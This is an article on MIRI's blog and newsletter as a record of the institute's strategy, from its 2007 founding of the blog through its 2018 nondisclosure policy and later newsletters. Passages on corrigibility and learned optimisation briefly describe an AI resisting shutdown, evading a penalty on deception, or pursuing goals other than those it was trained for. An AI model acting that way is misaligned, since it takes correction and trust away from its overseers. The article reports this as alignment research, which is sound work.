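# The MIRI Blog and Newsletter: the Institute's Public Record of Strategy

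## The blog, the newsletter and their gaps

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI that is smarter than humans in most or all kinds of thinking. For most of its history it worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, but since 2024 it has prioritized policy and public communication. It has kept a blog since 2007 and has sent out a newsletter, with interruptions, since at least 2012. Its leaders have used both to tell supporters what they were working on, what they planned next and, occasionally, that a plan had failed.

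### Origins and the change of name

MIRI has told its own history more than once, and the versions differ. Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in 2023, gave the most candid one in January 2024, in the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. According to Bourgon, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked into what he called "the Friendly AI problem" and decided that the assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in clear reasoning and in threats to human survival. Mathematical research became a priority in 2013, and more engineering-heavy research in 2017.

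The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), published under MIRI's earlier name, gave supporters a different account. It said the institute had argued since its founding in 2000 that self-improving AI threatened humanity, and Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director, counted twelve years of movement-building where Bourgon counts about six. Bourgon's version flatters the founders less, which is some reason to prefer it. But it is still an insider's account, written more than twenty years after the events to introduce another change of direction, and it suits his argument at the time that MIRI should drop any belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong.

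MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, launched its blog in May 2007 for research and outreach updates, videos, papers, events and science news, according to KurzweilAI's *Singularity Institute Blog Launched* (2007). In 2010 and 2011 much of the blog was about money. In one run of six posts from those years in MIRI's archive, four concern fundraising drives. In one drive, Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, the head of a mobile software startup, matched $125,000 of gifts dollar for dollar.

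In August 2011 the institute also published a strategic plan and invited comments on it, in an effort to be more transparent. Staff announced it on the forum LessWrong as the "Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011" (Singularity Institute, 2011). On the blog, the same post is now titled *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (MIRI, 2011), with an added note that the plan is obsolete and a pointer to the priorities for 2013. The archive's fundraising posts also use the name "MIRI" when thanking donors for the 2010 drive, more than two years before the institute chose that name, though the December 2012 newsletter keeps the old one. Because MIRI edited some early posts after publishing them, their current wording may differ from the original.

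The new name followed from the sale of the Singularity Summit, the annual AI conference that the institute had run since 2006. Singularity University (2012), a Silicon Valley school for business and government leaders, announced on 6 December 2012 that it had acquired the conference. Two weeks later, Muehlhauser told supporters that most of the proceeds would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" and would not pay for daily operations. With the conference sold and the new Center for Applied Rationality taking over the teaching of reasoning skills, he declared the mission "Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research".

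MIRI attributed its change of name to possible confusion between two brands, both in the newsletter and in the announcement of 30 January 2013. In the announcement, MIRI (2013) added that researchers had disliked the idea of working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and had warned that an organisation's activities can change. Singularity University described the deal more openly in its press release, saying that it had also acquired the Singularity Institute brand and the singularity.org domain. A supporter who read only the institute's own announcements could have thought it changed its name as a courtesy, when it had sold the old one. MIRI opened its new site, intelligence.org, on 28 February (MIRI, 2013).

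### What the blog carries, and who stands behind it

The most important posts for following MIRI's course are its strategy updates, in which its leaders set out what the institute will work on and why. They sit among a good deal else. Six posts in a row from around the end of 2018, in MIRI's archive, comprise:

- a strategy update on new research
- a fundraiser, which ended at $946,981 from 345 donors against a second target of $1.2 million
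- a newsletter
- a notice that the programmer Edward Kmett had joined
- a review of the institute's activities in 2017
- an announcement of a new edition of Yudkowsky's book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*

Essays on AI and announcements of research results fill much of the rest. In late 2026, the front page also offers an e-book giveaway and official memos for policymakers, including a collection of Chinese government statements on AI governance.

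MIRI uses the label "MIRI Strategy" more loosely than the name suggests, filing fundraisers and annual reviews under it along with strategy updates. This makes sense because the fundraiser posts can contain strategy too. In its review of 2018, MIRI describes that year's growth as the pursuit of plans from the 2017 fundraiser post, so a reader who skipped the fundraisers would have missed part of the strategy.

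The person named at the top of a MIRI blog post did not necessarily write all of it. Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, explained in the first footnote to *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that the text was "an amalgam put together by a variety of MIRI staff" (MIRI, 2018). He endorsed it, supplied many of the ideas and wrote "a decent number of the words", and he added that bylines on the blog had worked roughly this way for some time. The update is nevertheless written in the first person and even includes childhood thoughts about infinity. Readers can safely quote such a post as the view of its named author and as MIRI's position, but any given phrase may be someone else's.

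MIRI has since distinguished more clearly between its authors' views and its own. The January 2024 update appeared under Bourgon's name and thanked six colleagues, one of whom, the research manager Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote with the new order of priorities. Later posts in the "MIRI Single Author Series" open with a notice that they "do not claim to speak for all of MIRI", whereas Soares had put his notice in a footnote. By contrast, a 2026 post by Aaron Scher on MIRI's front page is endorsed by Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky "on behalf of MIRI".

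Readers mostly respond to MIRI's posts on other sites. MIRI copies many posts to LessWrong, which developed around Yudkowsky's writing on rationality, and to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The 2024 update appeared on both with the same text. On the EA Forum, one commenter asked how confident MIRI was that a foundational research organisation could make a difference in policy, and others debated whether enhancing human intelligence was more promising than halting AI.

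Readers sometimes catch mistakes in these comments. When the July 2024 newsletter listed a Bloomberg interview with Yudkowsky as new, a reader of MIRI (2024) on LessWrong pointed out that it was a year old. The issue on the blog now begins with a correction by the issue's editor, Harlan Stewart, dated 15 July 2024. That May, Stewart had added a similar note to a claim from the news site Politico that some leading AI companies were not honouring their voluntary safety commitments. Errors of fact in recent newsletters therefore get dated corrections, whereas the old posts did not get them when the institute changed its name.

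### The newsletter

The December 2012 issue was a long, chatty bulletin for a community. It had a letter from Muehlhauser, followed by a fundraising drive, a report on a week-long mathematics workshop whose four participants estimated they had produced the equivalent of one to three papers, a list of new research associates, and thanks to a volunteer who had transcribed conference talks. It also summarised a study of 257 predictions about AI. According to a note added later, the study's findings rest on an error in the data.

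By July 2017 the newsletter had shrunk enough for a busy researcher to scan. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, reposted that month's issue on its site. The issue's opening paragraph gives the main news. MIRI had received its largest donation to date, $1.01 million from an investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Four full-time researchers had joined and two had left, and research priorities had "shifted somewhat". Ten bullet points follow under three headings, for research, general updates, and news and links. Six of the ten link to work from outside MIRI, half of that from the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI. The research items are bare titles such as "Futarchy Fix", with no explanation for readers new to the subject.

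Issue 126, from June 2026, is written for a different audience than the 2017 issue, which told readers about research. It mostly contains things for readers to share or do. MIRI leads with AI StopWatch, its new daily news service, and then asks readers to review and recommend a documentary, *The AI Doc*, which had sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days. The issue lists an opinion piece in the Washington newspaper The Hill, television clips and a talk that went viral on TikTok. It covers six new research papers in two sentences and a link. MIRI also gives the time and address of a protest march in San Francisco and asks readers to contact their political representatives.

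Alana Horowitz Friedman and Rob Bensinger signed it. Stewart took charge of the newsletter in April 2024, working with Bensinger, and was still the named author of issue 124 on 2 December 2025. Friedman and Bensinger signed issue 125 on 19 March 2026, according to a copy of the blog's front page in Longterm Wiki's *MIRI Blog (Machine Intelligence Research Institute)*. Issues have also become less frequent. They came monthly in the spring and summer of 2024, but issue 126 is billed as a round-up of the quarter.

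### Two silences

MIRI sent out no newsletter between 30 July 2022 and April 2024, a gap of about twenty months. The last issue before the gap opened with *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. MIRI (2022) summarised it as Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting AI to cause an existential catastrophe and for thinking that existing research, including MIRI's, was not succeeding in preventing one.

The gap in strategy updates was longer and began earlier. In *2020 updates and strategy*, posted on 21 December 2020, Soares reported that MIRI's main research push had "largely failed" and that the institute's leaders were looking for other plans. The next strategy update came in January 2024, just over three years later.

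The blog remained active. According to a copy of its feed at the news reader Innoreader, its posts from autumn 2023 included an essay on how AI had ceased to be a science, comments on the safety policies that AI companies had drawn up for a British government summit, and Bourgon's remarks to a forum at the US Senate on 6 December. MIRI's staff wrote much less about the institute than about AI.

Bourgon's update covered what the essays had left out about 2021 and 2022. In those years the institute searched for more promising plans, talked with other people who worked on AI risk, and wrote up its views. It kept its two older research programmes going on a smaller scale, without trying to enlarge the mathematical team. It also helped set up a shared office for other organisations, such as the alignment group Redwood Research. The essays had been public all along, but donors who relied on strategy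 updates did not learn how the rest of the effort had gone until 2024.

MIRI had bigger news in 2023, when Bourgon took over from Soares as head of the institute, on a trial basis in February and officially in June. Gretta Duleba, the new communications manager, announced the change in October, in a post where MIRI conceded that it was "somewhat overdue" in making the changes public. Yudkowsky had become chair of the board. Duleba also disclosed that he, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical research was most promising, and that the board had given each of them a separate budget to fund the work he believed in. This was a significant disclosure to make in passing, since MIRI's posts usually present the views of a group of staff.

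Some of MIRI's change of course reached the general public before the institute announced it to supporters. In March 2023 Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new AI training runs, and the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week. MIRI told its supporters in a strategy update ten months later that policy now came ahead of research.

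The newsletter returned in April 2024 after "a hiatus since July 2022". In that one issue, Stewart told subscribers about the new strategy, the new leadership, the TIME article and the Senate forum. He also introduced a technical governance team to research how governments could design, verify and enforce limits on AI development. The team had two members and hoped to have five to eight by the end of the year.

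Stewart gave no reason for the hiatus. Duleba explained only that the strategy news would come even later because she had split it into several posts to avoid delaying the staff announcement. MIRI's 2018 policy of keeping research results private by default does not explain the silence either, since a change of chief executive is not a research result.

The closest thing to an explanation is in the October 2023 post, where Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he himself had not "seen many hopeful paths before us". He was explaining why he had handed over the lead, not why the institute had gone quiet. Still, his remark fits the three years without a strategy update, since leaders without a plan have little to put in one. MIRI also had fewer occasions to explain its strategy because it held no fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025, and its earlier fundraising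 appeals had explained part of it.

Low morale explains the gap in the newsletter less well. Issues were still coming out in July 2022, nineteen months after Soares reported the failure, and they were still missing through 2023, when MIRI had more news than it had had in years. The newsletter came back once the communications team was growing and Stewart had joined to run it, so a staff shortage is the more likely cause, though neither Stewart nor Duleba gave that as the reason.

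## Research and essays in public, 2013 to 2018

### The 2013 strategy

When the institute sold its conference, Muehlhauser promised a pivot to research. In April 2013, he told supporters in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013) that the institute would put less effort into public outreach and concentrate on "Friendly AI math research". The decision followed dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders.

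Muehlhauser doubted that more outreach by MIRI would achieve much. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was already doing more of it, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was starting to, and MIRI could not match either university's prestige. He also cut back on papers that explained existing ideas, partly because the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was about to publish a book on superintelligence. He still valued research into how AI might develop and which interventions would help, but few people could do it well, so more funding could not easily produce more of it.

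Muehlhauser divided research on Friendly AI into philosophy and mathematics. Nobody could yet state the philosophical problems precisely, such as how to work out what humans would value if they knew more, but the mathematical ones were ready for mathematicians to work on. One was the "Löbian obstacle", in which a system that reasons by formal proof runs into paradox if it tries to prove that a successor reasoning the same way is trustworthy. A mathematician could enjoy such a problem without sharing MIRI's worries about AI. As evidence, Muehlhauser pointed out that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft result within hours after it appeared on the blog.

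A single comment from Gowers was weak support for a research programme. The argument also favoured problems that outsiders would easily take up, which may not be the ones that matter most for safety. MIRI hoped to close that gap over time by turning the philosophical problems into mathematical ones, as Claude Shannon had done with the idea of information.

MIRI expected a workshop of four to eight people to cost about $5,000, and Muehlhauser preferred to run several rather than hire researchers before he knew how best to produce the work. The first workshop, in November 2012, had produced a way for a system to assign probabilities to statements about its own beliefs, which partly avoids a limit that the logician Alfred Tarski proved in 1936.

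The blog asked readers to send mathematicians to MIRI and continued to discuss strategy. Muehlhauser published interviews with experts there, and MIRI posted an October 2013 strategy discussion with Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell and a critic of the institute. Eight months after the shift, Muehlhauser began a multi-part review of what had and hadn't worked. MIRI continued its other kinds of writing for a time. Its *2013 in Review* (2014) lists four papers aimed at journals and four book chapters among that year's strategic and explanatory work.

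Workshops also turned out to help MIRI recruit. Nate Soares was working at Google when he attended one in December 2013, and MIRI offered him a job soon afterwards. *MIRI's New Executive Director* (Krakovna, 2015) announced in May 2015 that Soares would succeed Muehlhauser, who was leaving for GiveWell. In *Taking the reins at MIRI*, Soares listed a dozen papers from his first year and a research guide for students who wanted to enter the field. He kept Muehlhauser's direction and made a larger research team one of his top priorities. In his August 2016 strategy update (MIRI, 2016), he wrote that technical progress on alignment had been MIRI's primary goal since 2013 and that nearly everything else it did supported that goal.

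MIRI (2016) took questions on the EA Forum that October, and readers could ask how its shift toward research had gone. Rob Bensinger, who ran research communications, replied that the institute had added two researchers in 2014 and four in 2015, and guessed that staff now spent about six hours on research for every hour on outreach. Outreach hours were probably rising anyway, because many more people had become interested in AI risk, but they now went mostly into talking with AI researchers.

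### Two research agendas

MIRI set out its mathematical programme in December 2014, in an overview it later retitled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). Soares and Fallenstein asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. "Agent foundations" became MIRI's name for this mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should believe, decide and reason about itself.

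Soares and Fallenstein used the history of computer chess to explain why theory should come first. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. The tree is far too large for anyone to build that player, but it is hard to justify trust in a practical chess program without the idea of the tree. MIRI wanted an equivalent for intelligence in general.

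One open problem concerns counterfactuals, or what would happen if an agent did something other than what it will in fact do. A program might, for example, play the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A program using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and therefore betrays it. But the copy runs the same code and must make the same move, so the program is considering outcomes that cannot occur, where the moves differ. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory theory that handles such logical links, especially when the other player is only a near copy.

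Another problem is corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. In the toy version, the designer must give the AI preferences that lead it to shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, but that give it no reason to cause or prevent the press. MIRI researchers argued that simply penalising deception does not work, because a clever agent would look for behaviour that the definition of deception doesn't cover.

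The agenda used plainer language than Muehlhauser had in 2013. A reader of the EA Forum notice *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* welcomed the change, having found the earlier talk of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI silly and off-putting.

In May 2016 Jessica Taylor announced a second agenda, which was to take up about half of the institute's research time. It started from the question of what would follow if techniques like those of the machine learning of the time produced general AI (MIRI 2016). The 2014 agenda was not based on any view of when such AI would arrive or how it would work. The new one was based on the assumption that it might arrive within twenty years, according to slides from an August workshop at MIRI.

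*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight problems. One of them, ambiguity identification, is the problem of getting a system to notice when its training data do not settle a case. A classifier that has seen tanks only on cloudy days and empty fields only on sunny ones should ask a person about a tank in sunshine. A system with conservative concepts would instead exclude doubtful cases without asking. MIRI's accompanying post, *New paper: Alignment for advanced machine learning systems* (2016), illustrated the difference with a cooking robot in a house with an empty fridge and a cat. A robot that identifies ambiguity asks whether cats are food, while one with conservative concepts assumes that they are not.

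### Logical induction

The best-known result of these years, logical induction, came from the older agenda. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, introduced the problem of logical uncertainty by asking for the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi. A sensible person who cannot calculate it gives each possible digit a probability of about 10%. Standard probability theory does not allow this answer. It assumes a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and the definition of pi fixes the digit, so the right one must get probability 1 and the other nine 0.

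By April 2016 MIRI's researchers had one method that respected logical relations between unproved statements and another that picked up statistical patterns, such as the apparent randomness of pi's digits. To their surprise, the simple versions of the two did not fit together. Scott Garrabrant found a method that did both (on his walk to work, according to a colleague) and published it with four co-authors that September in *Logical Induction*. The paper starts from the idea of a market.

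Each mathematical statement φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for φ on day *n*, written ℙ<sub>n</sub>(φ), is the price at which it will buy or sell that share, so a probability of 50% means a price of 50 cents. The reasoner meets the "logical induction criterion" if no efficient trading strategy that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from these prices. A strategy is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Without this limit on computing time, no reasoner could meet the criterion, because a trader with unlimited time could work out the answers and bet on them.

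Suppose the reasoner keeps charging 30 cents for shares in claims that particular very distant digits of pi are 7s. About one share in ten pays out $1, so a trader who sells a share in each claim gains around 20 cents a share on average, and by pacing the sales it can keep its possible losses below a fixed sum. Its profits would grow without limit, so a reasoner that meets the criterion must eventually lower the price to about 10 cents. The criterion also makes prices respect logical relations in the long run. If "this program outputs 3" and "this program outputs 4" each cost 60 cents, a trader can sell both for $1.20 and owe at most $1.

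MIRI's *New paper: Logical induction* (2016) describes what else a reasoner using logical induction can do. If a brilliant mathematician such as Ramanujan kept producing conjectures that turned out to be true, the reasoner would learn to expect the next ones to be true long before it could check them. It can also hold beliefs about its own beliefs. Given a series of statements of the form "my probability for this statement is below 50% today", it settles on probabilities extremely close to 50%, which vary so irregularly that no efficient method can tell whether they are above or below 50%.

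MIRI called the algorithm "theoretical rather than practical" and compared it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal learning from observation. Unlike Solomonoff's theory, the algorithm can in principle run on a computer, but it is far too slow to use. The criterion also concerns only the long run. A reasoner may be badly wrong for any finite time as long as its errors do not let a trader win without limit, so the criterion gives little assurance to someone who has to trust a particular system on a particular day.

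Soares was "cautiously optimistic" that logical induction would help with decision theory and with learning what people want. For example, if a person makes a losing move at chess, an AI should conclude that the person failed to see the consequences, not that they wanted to lose. A year earlier, Soares had named five large problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. On the EA Forum, he counted logical induction as serious progress on two, perhaps three, of them. Its uses in alignment were still to come, and slides by Andrew Critch, a co-author, listed posing and solving new alignment problems with the method among the paths forward.

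### An outside assessment, and the money

Six days before the paper appeared, MIRI announced a $500,000 grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder run by staff of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. The grant was MIRI's largest to date and came with a long critique. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, all on agent foundations. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the papers, and the programme officer Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

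Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one praised a paper on programs that reason about their own proofs. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. It also judged, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might support. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It still made a smaller grant because its judgment might be wrong, because few others worked on the problem full time, and because MIRI had drawn attention to alignment early. It hoped the machine-learning agenda would do better but was not confident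 that it would.

MIRI (2016) told its readers that the reviews were "generally negative" and linked to them. Soares called the criticisms reasonable, but argued that two papers the reviewers had found unimportant had led directly to logical induction. The outside academics had not seen that result because MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and the adviser Paul Christiano had heard it presented. The assessment is therefore good evidence of how experts saw the earlier papers, but much weaker evidence about the best work of the period.

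In a longer reply, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) traced the dispute to two questions. Compared with the advisers, he thought it would be much harder to align a smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and easier for basic research to change what kind of AI came first. A review of individual papers could not test either belief.

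Soares also published the forecasts he had sent before the reviews, which show that MIRI had expected the lukewarm reception. He gave a 60% chance that an outside reviewer would call the first of the two precursor papers "meh", and 20% each to "good" and "bad". For the second, he wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result incorrect, but one reviewer found gaps in a central proof, and Taylor posted clarifications.

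MIRI's *October 2016 Newsletter* (2016) covered the grant, the paper and a fundraiser. The institute had grown considerably since January 2013, when its *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) reported $93,000 raised towards a matching target of $115,000, with eleven days left. By 2015 it was spending $1.65 million a year and taking in slightly less. In 2016 it combined its summer and winter appeals into one, which fell $160,000 short. MIRI said that donors made up the difference in November and December, but that it was still short of funds for hiring. The next year Open Philanthropy made a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017).

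### Predictions and scores

Soares had written in his reply that outsiders would find MIRI's mathematical intuitions easier to judge once it had a record of solving problems or failing to. He was already keeping a record of sorts, predicting how much progress the team would make in each research area and scoring the results afterwards. Garrabrant took over the predictions in March 2018. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) showed several years together, on a scale from 1 ("limited" progress) to 5 ("sizable").

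| Research area | 2015: predicted, scored | 2016: predicted, scored | 2017: predicted, scored | 2018: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and learning from inside the world | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | 3 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Reasoning about smarter agents | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 2 |
| Tolerance of designers' errors | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| Specifying values | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | 1 |

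Eight of the fifteen scored predictions were exactly right. The misses in 2016 matter most, because the new machine-learning agenda focused on error tolerance and value specification, and both fell short of Soares's expectations. Reasoning about smarter agents, which he had made a lower priority, did far better. Logical induction may partly explain this, since it shows how a reasoner can trust its own future beliefs.

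Garrabrant also regrouped the research into new categories, three of which had scores from earlier years. In those three, six of nine predictions were exactly right. MIRI warned that this made its predictions look better than they were, because the new grouping let a failure in one area cancel out an unexpected success in another. MIRI was candid about this, but the same small group made the predictions, did the research and scored the results. The scores also left out work that MIRI did not expect to publish soon, which by then included a line of research begun in 2017.

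### The essays

MIRI had admitted to its critics that its explanations might be weak. In 2017 and 2018 its researchers published essays on the blog that argued for MIRI's work in ordinary language. The best known, Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), answers people who say that general AI is too far off for useful work today.

Yudkowsky started from an experiment in which students sat in a room as smoke came in. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those in groups tended to look at each other's calm faces and stay put. He concluded that people hold back for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, yet people leave when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and that nobody will be embarrassed to leave.

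In his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence," Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event will make it socially acceptable to worry about general AI in the way a fire alarm makes it acceptable to leave a building. Even leading scientists, he wrote, have often thought a breakthrough was decades away five years before it happened, so their predictions cannot serve as the alarm. He concluded that people who wait for a signal that makes concern respectable will start too late. He pointed to both of MIRI's agendas, and to a similar list of problems by researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere, as work that could begin immediately.

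In a MetaFilter discussion of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, one reader objected that AI has the opposite history and had been ten years away for longer than he had been alive. He had a point about past forecasts, but failed early predictions also suggest that people judge the distance badly, which Yudkowsky's argument required. An objection that is harder to answer is that the argument would have worked equally well in 1960. It shows that a lack of alarm is no reason to wait, but not whether the work available at a given time is worth doing.

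Other essays made the case for MIRI's approach. "Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia" (2017) is a dialogue in which a security professional explains to a philanthropist why secure software requires a different way of thinking from ordinary careful programming. Yudkowsky's "The Rocket Alignment Problem" describes a world where people build rockets before they understand orbits, to show why researchers might study simple mathematical cases before steering a real system. "Embedded Agency" (2018), by Garrabrant and Abram Demski, reintroduces the agent foundations problems through the difficulties of an agent that is part of the world it is trying to understand and change.

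## Research kept private, 2017 to 2020

### New directions and a larger team

While its researchers were writing these essays, MIRI was starting research it planned to keep private. It told supporters about this work in April, in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). Senior staff now thought that general AI might arrive sooner than they had expected. Money and talent were flowing into the field, and leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI openly named general AI as their goal. DeepMind's AlphaGo had also gone, within months and without any great conceptual advance, from unable to beat the weakest professional Go players to dominating the strongest. The shift in MIRI's estimates was modest. Its researchers disagreed with each other, and their combined view still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built general AI by 2035.

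MIRI planned to spend 2017 exploring new directions in safety research, but didn't know whether the results would also help people build more powerful AI. It therefore planned to keep this work private until at least late 2017, partly to avoid speeding up the development of general AI and partly so that researchers wouldn't have to weigh the risks of each new result. In the autumn it would decide whether to make some projects public. MIRI added in a footnote that writing up results takes researchers' time but is often worth it, a judgment it had reversed by the end of 2018.

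Work on the 2016 machine learning agenda slowed at the same time. According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), the agenda's problems had looked less tractable than the institute's other research, and the people working on them moved on to other projects.

In that December's fundraiser, MIRI (2017) said it wanted to grow by hiring about ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers. It had previously planned to grow slowly and level off at 13 to 17 researchers. Engineers could help run experiments that MIRI had already thought of, so it no longer had to rely on finding people who could do original research with little guidance. It warned donors not to expect quick success, because in experiments "most things tried don't work."

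### Deconfusion

In his November 2018 post "2018 Update: Our New Research Directions", Soares wrote that the new work aimed at what MIRI calls deconfusion, which he defined as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

Soares's example is infinity. At ten, he was confused about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides, which seems to leave 8 equal to 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he could think about infinity clearly, although he was a weaker mathematician than they were, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since worked out.

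Soares thought that people's concepts for AI were as confused as the concept of infinity was before Cantor. A program that plays Go reasons only about a board, so nobody has to worry that it will take over the world, however much computing power it has. Some dangers arise only when a system reasons about the real world. But Soares could not say exactly what that means, or why a hunter-gatherer's idea of a forest full of spirits counts as a picture of the world when a chessboard does not.

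Developers could build powerful AI without clearing any of this up. They train today's neural networks by gradient descent, repeatedly making small adjustments to a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. This works whether or not anyone understands the resulting network. Soares compared it with evolution, which favoured genes that spread but produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. A network trained to pursue one goal might likewise come to pursue a different one that coincided with it only during training.

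MIRI therefore looked for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that people could understand and direct from the start. These had to be as widely applicable as gradient descent, but did not have to be as fast. Researchers also tried to work out parts of thinking in a form they could inspect, and experimented with deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into software. They wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. The ideas came from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had begun an earlier version about three years before.

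MIRI gave no technical details beyond this outline. Soares admitted that the evidence of progress was mostly abstract argument, with few demonstrations, but he was confident about the programme and wrote that nobody at MIRI expected it "to die soon". He reported a solution to the original version of a problem from the 2014 agenda, on how an agent can trust successors that reason as it does, and said that a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually." MIRI still listed the paper as forthcoming in May 2019.

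Even the outline drew technical objections. In the comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a LessWrong post linking to the update, Charlie Steiner doubted that new foundations would make AI much simpler, since any model that can recognise a cat is going to be complicated. John Maxwell thought MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" to mean both finding the best value of a mathematical function and changing the world to suit one's preferences. A group trying to become less confused would want this kind of help, and MIRI would get less of it under its new policy.

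### The argument for privacy

MIRI called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI gave five reasons:

- It was in a hurry to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe.
- Outsiders would get little from half-formed ideas. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, but other scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.
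- Researchers would find important ideas sooner if they did not have to explain their hunches or defend them to a wide audience.
- Ideas about alignment might also help others build more powerful AI, and researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this.
- Even when such a worry turned out to be silly, researchers could share an idea with colleagues first and judge later whether it was safe to publish.

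Soares used two pieces of mathematics to show why MIRI could not simply publish the safe results and hold back the rest. One is interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. If a number lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. This keeps rounding errors within known limits but makes no calculation faster, so its discoverer could have told everyone without speeding up AI. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though it cannot pick out pictures of cats by itself and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. Someone who judged it only by its immediate uses would have called it harmless. MIRI did not know which of the two its own ideas would resemble, and thought it might take a very long time to find out.

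This argument may be too broad, since it applies to almost any basic research, including logical induction, which MIRI had checked for dangers and then published. Soares also conceded that the worry matters less if general AI is close, because MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence how others build it. MIRI had begun the private work just after deciding that general AI might be closer than it had thought. But its researchers still disagreed about the timing, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if general AI came soon.

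The claim that researchers think more freely in private rested on their own reports. MIRI had held closed retreats and set aside closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would get out without a long process. Researchers, including Soares, said their brainstorming went further there. David Manheim, a LessWrong commenter, recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing some defences in public for fear of giving attackers ideas. The reports are plausible, but Soares cited no comparison of the results of open and closed sessions. People may also enjoy retreats for reasons unrelated to secrecy. In its next strategy update, MIRI (2020) wrote that much of the energy of small research retreats presumably comes from their novelty and limited length.

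Even if the reports are right, they justify private discussion more than withholding results. Researchers could brainstorm in private and publish whatever later proved safe. Soares would have replied that it takes years to tell what is safe, so the case for privacy depends mostly on how dangerous the ideas are and much less on how freely people think.

MIRI's own experience also counts against the idea that explaining research slows it down. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three outside collaborators published "Risks from Learned Optimization", on how a trained system might develop goals of its own. MIRI (2019) said that producing the paper had "significantly clarified our own thinking" and that it was extremely happy with the research others had done in response. However, the paper was finished, and the policy was meant mainly for unfinished work.

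### Costs and critics

Soares conceded that keeping research private had five drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, and harder to raise money. It would give up chances to speed up other people's research and get less feedback from them. Secrecy would also bring social and practical burdens. He planned to offset some of the recruiting problem and was not very worried about slowing other people down, but he expected MIRI to face the remaining drawbacks in full.

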